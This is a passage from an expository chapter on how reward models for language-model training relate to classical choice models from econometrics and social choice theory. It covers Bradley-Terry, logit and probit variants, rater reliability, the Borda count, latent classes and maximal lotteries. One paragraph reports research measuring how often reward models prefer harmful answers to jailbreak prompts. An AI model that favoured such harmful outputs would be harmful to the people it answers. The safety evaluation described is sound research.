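The clearest case of reinvention in this chapter is *Beyond Binary Preferences* by Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who replaced the hand-set numbers with thresholds estimated from the data. They call this the first principled framework for using graded preferences in reward models, but their main formula is the ordered-response formula in Cattelan's review, with a neural network supplying the scores. They also prove that the thresholds must be symmetric around zero if the order of the two answers makes no difference,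 a condition Cattelan states in one sentence. They cite Peter McCullagh's 1980 article on ordered categories in general, but nothing by Rao and Kupper, Davidson, Tutz or Agresti.

Their experiments give some idea of how much performance was lost because of the delay. They trained three language models on two datasets and compared the symmetric version of their method with three hand-set methods. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the symmetric version had the best average in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Compared with the best hand-set method in each combination, its results ranged from 3.9 points worse to 5.3 points better, with a mean gain of about half a point.

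The ordered model's advantage was larger in predicting the grades themselves. In one test, its predictions were within one grade of the labeller's 72.5 per cent of the time. Models trained with hand-set methods reached at most 49 per cent, even after Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to their scores. Better-sized gaps between rewards could matter in training with a KL penalty, which depends on those gaps, but Afsharrad and colleagues did not train a language model with these rewards. However, *When Less Is More* (2025) finds that simple two-way choices can recover a ranking better than graded comparisons.

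### Length and style

Sports statisticians have long had to separate a team's strength from its circumstances. Agresti added a term for home advantage to a Bradley-Terry model of baseball:

P(1 beats 2) = σ( d + γz )

Here z records which team is at home, and γ measures how much playing at home helps. The analyst estimates γ together with the scores, then sets z = 0 to compare the teams as if on neutral ground.

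For chatbots, z can be the difference in length between two answers. Suppose two chatbots are equally good but judges favour the wordier one 62 per cent of the time. Without the extra term, the wordier chatbot's estimated score is half a point higher. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues made this kind of correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares chatbots with a fixed opponent. Before the correction, the same chatbot's win rate ranged from 23 to 64 per cent depending on whether it was told to be concise or verbose. Afterwards the range was 42 to 52 per cent, and the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Later that year Chatbot Arena's developers adjusted their ranking for length, headings, lists and bold type, and described the method as a standard statistical technique.

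Adding a variable to a logistic regression is textbook practice, so this looks like convergence on an obvious formula. The delay also did its most visible harm here, because earlier leaderboards gave chatbots credit for verbosity. Adjusting for length has a risk, though, since a longer answer may be better because it is more complete. In Cattelan's data, students who knew French were much more likely to choose Paris. An analyst who treated their French as a nuisance variable would have removed a good reason for the choice.

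### Unreliable raters

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene studied how to combine the judgements of several clinicians when nobody knows the correct answer. Their algorithm guesses the correct answers, estimates each clinician's error rates from those guesses, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats. Crowd-BT, published by Xi Chen and colleagues in 2013, brought the idea to comparisons. Each rater has a reliability η, and

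P(rater prefers 1 to 2) = η·σ(d) + (1 − η)·σ(−d)

When two answers' scores differ by 2, a rater with η = 0.9 prefers the better one 80 per cent of the time. A rater with η = 0.5 is guessing, so their votes have no effect on the scores. A rater with η = 0.1 usually picks the worse answer, so the model counts their votes in reverse. The formula treats all disagreement as error, even where people have different tastes.

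The reward-model losses of InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 3 have no term for rater reliability, so these recipes dropped the idea. InstructGPT's developers instead screened contractors before hiring them. One reason for the omission is that Dawid and Skene's method needs several people to judge the same item, whereas preference datasets often have one label per pair. Developers could avoid this problem by checking each labeller against the reward model's predictions. Cattelan describes another check, in which engineers tested the reliability of aircraft-wiring experts by looking for circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. That check requires each expert to make comparisons that share items.

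Random mistakes may do little harm even without a correction. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of their labels at random, the reward model did as well as before, and it still learned something useful when they replaced half. Shared biases are more serious, since the errors do not cancel out. If most labellers favour long answers, Crowd-BT would rate those labellers as reliable because they agree with one another.

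## Similar answers and the independence assumption

The Bradley-Terry model covers a choice between two options. Economists who used the same mathematics in the 1960s and 1970s wanted to predict choices among several options, including ones that did not exist yet. Their model kept Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that adding a third option does not change the odds between the first two. This assumption fails when two options are nearly the same, which is common with text because almost every answer can be reworded without changing its meaning.

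### Forecasting a railway

McFadden (2000) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, that before the 1960s economists mostly applied their theory of choice to whole markets, as if one representative consumer had made all the purchases. Transport planners also worked with totals. McFadden explained in Access Magazine that they divided a city into zones and used a "gravity model", in which travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the journey time. Such a model was little use for predicting the effect of rerouting a bus or opening a new kind of train.

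In 1971 McFadden proposed to model each traveller's choice instead, drawing on Thurstone, Luce and Jacob Marschak. The result was the multinomial logit model, in which a person picks option i from a menu with probability

P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

where the sum covers every option on the menu. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Because the scores came from attributes such as fare and travel time, an analyst could add a planned railway to the sum. IIA makes the rest of the forecast easy, because the new option takes the same proportion of every existing option's share. Stata's *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation* gives an example in which people are twice as likely to drive as to walk. If a new bus attracts a quarter of them, half still drive and a quarter walk.

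McFadden tested the method on the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) railway near San Francisco before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. McFadden later said the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would use buses once BART was running. IIA would produce the overestimate of bus use if commuters saw the trains as a closer substitute for a bus than for a car, although McFadden does not offer that explanation.

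### A near-copy on the menu

The standard objection to the independence assumption dates to a 1960 review by the economist Gerard Debreu, according to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025). In the version taught in Bierlaire's *Nested logit*, commuters choose between a car and a bus that take equally long, and some buses are red and others blue. If the analyst lists the two colours as separate options, the logit model assigns a third of the commuters to each of the three options, so the car's share falls from a half to a third even though the buses differ only in colour.

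Suppose people who ask how to learn Spanish split evenly between answer A, which recommends evening classes, and answer B, which recommends moving to Madrid. A developer then adds A′, which is A with a few words changed. All three have the same score, so the logit model predicts that a third of people will choose each. But nobody who preferred B has a reason to switch, so the sensible prediction is a quarter each for A and A′ and a half for B.

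The error arises because the logit model draws Gumbel noise independently for each answer. Someone who likes evening classes more than average will like both A and A′ more than average, so the two noise terms should be positively correlated.

### Nested logit and correlated probit

Nested logit puts similar options into groups. A person chooses a group first and then an option within it. If A and A′ form one group and B stands alone, then

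P(A or A′) = S / ( S + exp(r_B) ), where S = ( exp(r_A/λ) + exp(r_A′/λ) )^λ

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the options in the group are more alike. With all scores at zero, S is 2^λ. At λ = 1 the formula reduces to ordinary logit and B gets 33 per cent. At λ = 0.5 B gets 41 per cent, and as λ approaches zero B's share approaches 50 per cent.

The analyst has to supply the groups, which is easy with four ways of getting to work. But a prompt has an unlimited number of possible answers and no obvious way to sort them. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a proof that the number of statistical tests needed to find the groups from data grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options.

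Correlated probit needs no groups. It uses Gaussian noise, like Thurstone's model, and allows a separate correlation between every two options. Suppose A, A′ and B have equal average values and equally variable noise, the noise terms of A and A′ have correlation ρ, and B's is independent of both. Then

P(B) = 1/4 + arcsin( (1 + ρ)/2 ) / 2π

This gives B a third of the choices when ρ is 0, 45 per cent when ρ is 0.9, and a half when A and A′ are perfect copies.

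Longer menus rarely have such a neat formula, so the analyst usually has to evaluate an integral with many dimensions. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* explains that researchers use simulation because computers can't do that integration. For 100 options, correlated probit also has 5,150 parameters, compared with 100 for logit, before the analyst removes redundant ones. The amount of computation required still limits economists who use richer models, including mixed logit, which allows for differing tastes. In *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation*, Schmidt (2026) found that the most accurate way of fitting one such model was too slow for a large supermarket dataset.

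### How a longer menu can reverse the reward

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, worked out how the assumption affects language-model training. In their main example, 60 per cent of people want one kind of answer, 40 per cent want another, and each person is indifferent between answers of the kind they want. If people always choose from two answers of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, the majority splits its choices evenly, and the three answers win 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the time. A logit model fitted to these choices scores the minority's answer higher by log(4/3), or 0.29. If people had instead always chosen from one answer of each kind, the majority's answer would have scored higher by log(3/2), or 0.41.

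Xu and colleagues also proved a general condition for the reversal. The minority's kind of answer gets the higher reward if the majority's share of the people is smaller than its kind's share of the answers on menus that contain both kinds. A mixed pair has one answer of each kind, so with pairs the majority's kind always gets the higher reward. With four answers per menu and a starting model that writes the majority's kind 80 per cent of the time, the threshold is 66 per cent, so a majority of 60 per cent is too small. Up to a point, a starting model that already writes what most people want therefore makes the problem worse.

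In the simulations with longer menus, the trained model ended up writing almost only minority answers. The result was this extreme partly because the KL penalty in that set-up matters less as the dataset grows. With β fixed at 1 and the same starting model, a reward gap of 0.29 would raise the share of minority answers only from 20 to 25 per cent.

They also trained real reward models, on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the labellers, with instructions to prefer concise answers 30 per cent of the time and informative ones 70 per cent. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time, however many answers it was shown. A reward model trained on 800 pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs. One trained on 800 sets of four answers, one from GPT-3.5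 and three from GPT-4, did so in less than 50 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The experiment used one prompt, simulated labellers and a deliberately unbalanced set of answers, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it occurs in practice.

Xu and colleagues mention splitting the longer menus into pairs as a remedy, but warn that it may have other flaws. It does not help if labellers mark only their favourite. In the example with two majority answers and one minority answer, each vote for the minority answer would count as two wins over majority answers, while each vote for a majority answer would count as only one win over the minority answer. The gap would still be 0.29 in the wrong direction. Splitting full rankings into pairs does solve the problem, because 60 per cent of labellers put both majority answers above the minority one, so every pair containing one of each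 splits 60 to 40. InstructGPT's developers used this method, so their reward model avoided the problem. Fitting a Plackett–Luce model to the full rankings in the example would exaggerate the majority's lead, giving a gap of 0.69 instead of 0.41.

Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual recipe, in which developers fit a reward model to pairs of answers and then train the language model to maximise the reward. They found that two less common methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, fail even on pairs. Both score an answer by the language model's probability for its exact wording. Suppose there are 10 ways to word the majority's answer and 100 ways to word the minority's. To match a 60–40 split in pairwise choices, inclusive learning makes each majority wording 1.5 times as likely as each minority wording. The 10 majority wordings together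 then get only 13 per cent of the probability. Long answers have more possible wordings, so Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers. DPO avoids this on pairs because it divides each answer's probability by its starting probability, which is already small for an answer with many equivalent wordings.

### What pairs cannot reveal

Developers could not have used ordinary preference data to replace logit with correlated probit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that with three or more options, infinitely many sets of averages and correlations give the same pairwise win rates. In the simplest case, the averages are equal and every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. In the example above, B's share of a three-way choice could be anywhere from a third to a half without changing the pairwise win rates.

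The difficulty remains when the averages differ. In a probit model, the win rate depends on the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the difference in noise. A win rate of 69 per cent could come from a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 2, or a gap of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. With three options, the model has four free parameters even after the analyst fixes the overall level and scale of the values, but there are only three pairwise win rates from which to estimate them.

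Asking people to pick the best of three options adds the missing information. Combined with pairwise win rates, these choices show how often people hold each of the six possible rankings, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that those frequencies determine all the averages and correlations. The amount of data needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and the researchers showed that no method could do much better.

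They then tested whether the extra information improves predictions. They gave each model a person's ranking of four options and had it predict which of two others that person would prefer. On synthetic data with equal averages and strong correlations, logit was right 50 per cent of the time and a probit model trained on best-of-three choices 79 per cent. On real preferences for jokes, films and sushi, the advantage almost disappeared. In 14 of the 16 comparisons, both models had the same median accuracy to the nearest percentage point, between 57 and 67 per cent. In the remaining two, the probit model was two points better in one and one point worse in the other. Probit trained on pairs did worse than logit in all 16. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the modest gains to strong differences in average popularity, which logit already captures. They did not test answers written by language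 models, where correlations could be stronger because so many answers are near-copies.

Correlations mattered more when the researchers used the models to design menus. All the models selected fatty tuna as the best single sushi to offer. For a menu of two, logit selected fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to the same people. The probit model trained on best-of-three choices selected tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion, and more people found their favourite on that menu. RLHF scores each answer separately, so it resembles choosing a single item. A chatbot that offered several drafts at once would need to choose a set, as with the menu of two.

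### Near-copies in the dataset

Near-copies of answers can distort a reward model even with pairwise comparisons, if they are unevenly spread through the dataset. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proved this for labellers with different tastes. When every pair is compared equally often, the standard fit ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, so adding copies of one answer makes wins and losses against it count more.

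Suppose there are three descriptions of Paris, one each about romance, art and food. Romance beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, and art beats food 75 per cent of the time. Romance ranks first, with an average win rate of 60 per cent to art's 57.5. Adding a second description about food leaves romance at 60 per cent but raises art to 63, so art now ranks first although nobody's opinion has changed.

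Procaccia and colleagues produced the same kind of switch in an experiment where GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of labeller. The reward model favoured romance before they added near-copies and favoured art afterwards. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset, and with this weighting, adding the near-copies barely changed the scores. They draw no conclusion about how common such copies are in real datasets.

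Voting theorists also call this kind of switch a violation of "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but their condition is that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tests that condition. With two options, RLHF selected the one most people preferred, but it switched to the other when the researchers added a third. Luce's condition is that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is available. It can hold for every labeller individually while the voting condition fails for the group.

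### Why developers left the repairs out

Language-model developers kept the logit model but not the extensions that relax its independence assumption. The published recipes discussed so far use neither nested logit nor correlated probit. Researchers in the field knew some of the earlier work, so ignorance of econometrics does not explain this well. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues credited Luce, who had stated the independence assumption explicitly. More recent researchers also know the later work. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) cites McFadden's papers on logit and nested logit. Zeng, Viano and colleagues include a section on classical models of choice in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). They point out that the solution to the RLHF objective with a KL penalty is also a model of human choice, in which a person weighs reward against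 a penalty that may represent limited capacity to process information.

These papers do not show what the developers of InstructGPT knew in 2022. Some of them may never have come across nested logit, but knowing about it would probably have made little difference. The independence assumption concerns what happens when more options are added, and their reward model only had to predict the winner of a pair. Pooled pairs could not have revealed the correlations between similar answers, and the results on jokes, films and sushi suggest that collecting more informative data would have brought only a small benefit. The main reason for the omission is therefore that pairwise training rarely needed such corrections.

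That could change if developers collect choices from longer lists of answers. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) already trains language models on such choices using McFadden's multinomial logit, which makes the independence assumption matter again. Xu and colleagues mention another source of such data, software that suggests several replies to a customer-service agent and learns from the one the agent picks.

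### Menus and surveys

Choice modellers also learned to ask people about options they had never used. McFadden credits much of the improvement in forecasting since the 1970s to surveys that ask people what they would choose in well-structured hypothetical situations. The standard preference dataset lacks three features of this work.

Surveys often let people reject every option. An example in NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* has three unnamed brands and "None". When labellers compare two poor answers with scores of −3 and −4, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time, the same rate as for two good answers with scores of 4 and 3. If the form included "None" with a score of zero, labellers would reject both poor answers 94 per cent of the time and both good ones about 1 per cent of the time. Win rates between the answers alone don't show how good they are overall. This missing information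 does not affect training with a KL penalty, but it would help a developer find the prompts for which every answer is bad.

Choice modellers also ask which options a person really considered. EPFL's *Multinomial logit* notes that a commuter may have no driving licence or may not know that a bus exists, and calls working out the true set of options "tricky". *Logic-Logit* (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2026) reviews models in which people first screen out unsuitable options and then compare the rest. A labeller might similarly reject any answer with a factual error before considering style. In the customer-service example, the agent can also ignore the suggestions and write their own reply, so a log that lists only the suggestions omits one of the agent's options.

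The NYU Stern example gives the same respondent eight choices in a row. Linking a person's answers can reveal correlations that pooled pairs hide, because someone who prefers A to B will nearly always prefer A′ to B. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' results support this: on the synthetic data where logit was right half the time, a method that tracked who gave each rating was right 78 per cent of the time, almost matching the model trained on best-of-three choices. Developers could therefore learn which preferences go together while still collecting pairs, if they recorded who made each comparison and asked each labeller about related answers.

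## Pooling the judgements of different people

Preference datasets usually mix the judgements of many labellers, and developers fit a single score to all of them. This does little harm when labellers want the same thing and disagree only by mistake. When they want different things, the score is a compromise, and the fitting method determines how much each person's wishes count.

Suppose 60 per cent of people slightly prefer answer X, which is worth 1 to them, while answer Y is worth 0. The other 40 per cent strongly prefer Y, which is worth 5 to them, while X is worth 0. On average, X is worth 0.6 and Y 2.0. But if everyone picks the answer they like better, X wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry fit scores X higher by log 1.5, or 0.41.

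Noise in people's choices can help here. If everyone follows the logistic formula with b = 1, the first group picks X only 73 per cent of the time, while the second picks Y more than 99 per cent of the time. X then wins 44 per cent of comparisons overall, so Y gets the higher score. This happens because people with weak preferences make more mistakes, and their votes partly cancel out. The effect is limited because the second group already picks Y almost every time, so raising Y's value to them from 5 to 50 hardly changes the result. The effect also disappears when people choose more reliably, with X ahead again once b exceeds about 1.6.

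Training can then exaggerate the majority's lead. If the starting model writes X and Y equally often, the KL-penalised solution with β = 1 turns a score gap of 0.41 into a 60–40 split, matching the population. With β = 0.1, the same gap leads the model to write X 98 per cent of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses this narrowing as "preference collapse".

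### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, the day of the week, a momentary lapse or the criterion the labeller was told to apply. They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the alternatives. This is equivalent to a voting rule that gives points for each place in a voter's ranking.

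The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that for every answer y

average of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = average of P(y beats z)

where both averages run over the alternatives z. The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and list several later authors who rediscovered or restated it before it reached RLHF.

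*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. If every person compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest score, although three of the five like blue best. The fitted model predicts that people prefer red to blue 58 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent prefer blue.

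Whether red is the wrong answer depends on how strongly people feel. If each person's first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0, red has the highest average value, at 1.4 to blue's 1.2. Red is also nobody's last choice, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours such compromises. Critics object that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. If blue is instead worth 10 to the three people who put it first, and the other values stay the same, its average value is 6, and it beats red on average utility as well as by majority. The Bradley-Terry model still ranks red first, because the comparisons have not changed. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method that uses only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average utility.

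They also found that the ranking does come out right, apart from some unusual distributions, when each person's departure from an answer's average value is random, independent across answers and equally variable for every answer. Ordinary lapses of judgement may meet this condition, but differences in people's circumstances often do not. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Training on the users' comparisons removes this information, although it is only a small nuisance to the majority and is very valuable to everyone else.

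Borda voting also rewards dishonesty. If two of the three people who like blue best claimed that red was their last choice, red's total would fall to 5 and blue would win with 6. A labeller who understood the training method could likewise exaggerate a dislike to influence the chatbot.

### Axioms that pooled training violates

Social choice theorists, who study how groups can combine individual preferences, judge voting rules by axioms. One axiom is that an option should come first if it beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner. Blue is the Condorcet winner in the example above, but Bradley-Terry training doesn't rank it first. The training also violates the voting-theory version of independence of irrelevant alternatives described in the previous chapter. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Adding green puts red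 ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more options, any rule that always produces a group ranking must violate this independence condition, violate unanimity or let one person dictate the result. Violating the independence condition therefore counts only weakly against RLHF. Unanimity requires the group to rank A above B whenever every member does. Violating it would be more serious, because every standard voting rule satisfies it.

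Bradley-Terry training satisfies unanimity when each answer can have any score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this is no longer guaranteed when the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking even when some set of weights would do so. The proof covers a wide class of convex losses, so replacing the logistic loss with another in that class would not help.

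A small example based on their proof shows how this happens. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, in that order. Answer A scores 3 and 2, B scores 2 and 2, and C scores 1 and 1. D has 0.001 less detail than C and 0.001 more warmth. Sixty per cent of labellers like detail and like warmth ten times as much. The other 40 per cent dislike detail and like warmth half as strongly as they dislike detail. Both groups therefore prefer D to C, but the first group ranks A and B above C and D, while the second does the reverse. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the pairs gives detail a weight of about 0.2 and warmth about 0.1, so it ranks D below C. The large differences between the other answers determine the weights, and the difference between C and D is too small to change this.

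Halpern and colleagues describe the fixed-feature model as a convenient special case, since developers often train the whole network. They report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved the same failure for richer reward models. Perfect agreement is rare in practice, so these proofs show that a safeguard is missing but not how often its absence matters.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule that satisfies both axioms with fixed features. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy found that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can also make the axioms hold. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violated the axioms less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model on synthetic and real data. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) instead treat the choice of loss as a choice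 of voting rule, and design losses that correspond to rules other than Borda's.

Some developers already use a different rule, perhaps without intending to. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects reduce several people's votes on a pair to a single majority label before training. The result is Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. It would select blue in the colour example. It also treats a 51 per cent majority like a unanimous one, so it discards the little information the data contained about the minority. Where each pair has only one label, there is no majority to take and the Borda result applies.

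### Mixed logit and latent classes

Economists dealt with differences in taste by estimating how tastes vary. In mixed logit, also called random-coefficient logit, each person has their own weights w on an option's features φ(y), and the analyst estimates the distribution f(w) of those weights across the population:

P(1 beats 2) = ∫ σ( w·(φ(y₁) − φ(y₂)) ) f(w) dw

The model dates from about 1980. A latent-class model is the version with a small number of types of people, such as commuters who care mainly about cost and those who care mainly about time. The analyst has to infer each person's type from their choices.

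*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applied latent classes to language models, citing the econometric papers of 1980. Like Dawid and Skene's algorithm for clinicians, its method, EM-DPO, alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability that each labeller belongs to each type. The second trains one language model per type, weighting every labeller's comparisons by those probabilities, and updates the size of each type.

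Suppose two types of labeller are equally common, and one picks the shorter answer 80 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. After a labeller picks the shorter answer once, the probability that they belong to the first type is 73 per cent, and after three such choices in a row it is 95 per cent. The method therefore requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that developers who can release only one model should minimise the largest regret, meaning the most that any group loses compared with having its own model. In the example of X and Y, and ignoring the KL penalty, the best compromise gives X one time in six. Each group then loses 0.83 units of utility on average. This calculation treats a unit of utility as equal for both groups, which is hard to justify. A logit model measures utility relative to noise, so people who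 answer more consistently appear to care more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead changed the reward model, training it to predict a mean and a variance for each answer rather than a single score. The formula is Thurstone's 1927 model with a separate amount of noise for each answer. They tested it on Anthropic's early dataset, in which labellers judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The features of the text explained 89 per cent of the variation in estimated utility on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the researchers mixed the two. The drop showed that the method could detect the hidden criterion even though the training data did not identify it.

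They then looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one in 25 per cent of cases. A version that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer did so in 32 per cent of cases when it ranked answers by their average score, but in only 13 per cent when it used a pessimistic estimate, which penalises answers that people disagree about. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent with either ranking method, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model. They did not train a chatbot with these rewards.

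Mixed logit has also returned in a form close to the original. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO, which averages the predicted choice over a learned distribution of how sensitive people are to differences between answers. Personalised reward models go further and estimate each user's tastes. Few users provide enough comparisons to train a model of their own, so most methods combine shared reward components with different weights for each user. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

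### What anonymous pairs cannot reveal

Most of these methods need more than the standard dataset provides, as Chidambaram and colleagues proved. Suppose half the population has weights w and the other half has weights −w. For any pair, one half prefers answer 1 with probability σ(d) and the other with probability σ(−d). These probabilities add up to one, so the population as a whole splits 50–50 on every pair. A population indifferent to every feature would produce the same data, so collecting more comparisons would not distinguish the two populations.

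Choices among three answers distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half the people score A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. When asked for their favourite, 44 per cent choose A, 12 per cent choose B and 44 per cent choose C, whereas indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues used an econometric theorem from 2012 to show that one choice among three options per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, if the options vary enough and some mild conditions hold. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found the same remedy for correlated utilities.

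Choices among three or more options are needed only if each person gives a single, anonymous answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, proved that two pairwise comparisons from the same person also recover the distribution. In the divided population above, 39 per cent of people would prefer A to B and also B to C, compared with 25 per cent if everyone were indifferent. One comparison is enough if people respond only when their preference is strong. These proofs assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that everyone's weights have the same overall size, and that developers can ask about any combination of features.

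*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for DPO. With anonymous comparisons, standard estimators cannot measure how much people differ, but two labels from the same person allow an approximate correction. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that anonymous two-way labels cannot separate lasting differences between people from forced choices by people with no clear preference. The remedies that use two labels per person need a record of who made each comparison, which preference datasets typically omit, according to the 2026 paper by Ge and colleagues.

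### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another line of work does not assign scores to answers. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Imagine a game in which two players each name an answer. A player's payoff is the percentage of people who prefer their answer minus the percentage who prefer their opponent's.

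| Your answer | Opponent names A | Opponent names B | Opponent names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +40 | −20 |
| B | −40 | 0 | +20 |
| C | +20 | −20 | 0 |

A player who always names the same answer loses to an opponent who expects it. The safe strategy, called the maximal lottery, is to name A a quarter of the time, B a quarter and C half. Against A, this earns −40 a quarter of the time and +20 half the time, which averages zero. It also averages zero against B and C. The Borda count would instead select A, which has the highest average win rate, at 55 per cent.

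Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984. Halpern and colleagues report that others rediscovered the idea independently, first as a "game theory method" of voting in 2010 and then as the von Neumann winner in research on duelling bandits in 2015. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues developed and an earlier chapter mentioned, is the same game with two language models as the players. The aim is to find

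max over π, min over π′, of P( π beats π′ )

where P is the chance that a person prefers π's answer to π′'s. In practice, developers train a model against its own earlier or current answers and charge both players a KL penalty. *Jackpot!* proved that without the penalty the solution is the maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random. One variant, SPO, was openly based on social choice theory, so the Nash learning literature did not develop in complete isolation from it.

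*Jackpot!* also compares SPO with ordinary RLHF on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The model had to name its favourite of three colours and was trained on 2,048 simulated comparisons. With the five-person preferences described earlier, RLHF produced red almost every time and SPO produced blue. When the preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, RLHF settled on green by chance, while SPO gave each colour about a third of the time. These results confirm the theory in a setting with one prompt and one-word answers, but they give little evidence of how often cycles affect real chatbots.

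Maximal lotteries have a drawback that the colour experiment does not show. If one answer beats all the others by 51 to 49, the lottery gives it every time and ignores the 49 per cent. In the opening example with reliable choices, it always selects X, however much the minority values Y. The lottery's advantage in average utility appears only in the worst case. For utilities between 0 and 1 and a large rationality parameter b, Halpern and colleagues report that the best possible answer can have about b/2 times the average utility of the lottery's choice. No method with one comparison per person can guarantee a better ratio. For RLHF without a KL penalty, the worst ratio is at least about b and may grow as fast as b².

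### Use in published recipes

None of the published recipes discussed so far estimates types of labeller or trains towards a maximal lottery. Raheja and Pochhi classify the most common methods, including PPO-based RLHF and DPO, as Bradley-Terry methods. The closest parallel is NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, which used a pairwise AI judge to make comparisons similar to those in self-play methods such as SPO. But the judge was a single model trained on pooled preferences, so any disagreement between labellers was averaged before the comparisons began.

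Mixed logit and latent classes therefore count as dropped from published training recipes, although academics have revived them and credited the economists. Maximal lotteries were clearly reinvented in research on voting and bandits, but their use in production training is not yet documented. Missing labeller records explain some of this, and so does the computing needed, since EM-DPO trains a separate language model for each type of labeller. Developers also have less reason to change when people mostly agree, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pooled training has worked well on such tasks. Companies may be using personalised reward models without saying so, particularly where they can link many choices to one account.

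## Scoring answers by separate criteria

A labeller's preference between two answers combines judgements about accuracy, completeness, tone and everything else. Decision analysts usually score each quality separately. Their standard method is multi-attribute utility theory, the subject of Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook. Language-model developers now do something similar when they score answers against a rubric.

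### Keeney and Raiffa's method

The analyst and the client begin by listing the attributes that matter to the decision. They score each attribute from 0, for the worst level on offer, to 1, for the best. The total is

u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where the u's are the scores and the weights w add up to one. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes the same recipe of scaling, weighting and adding.

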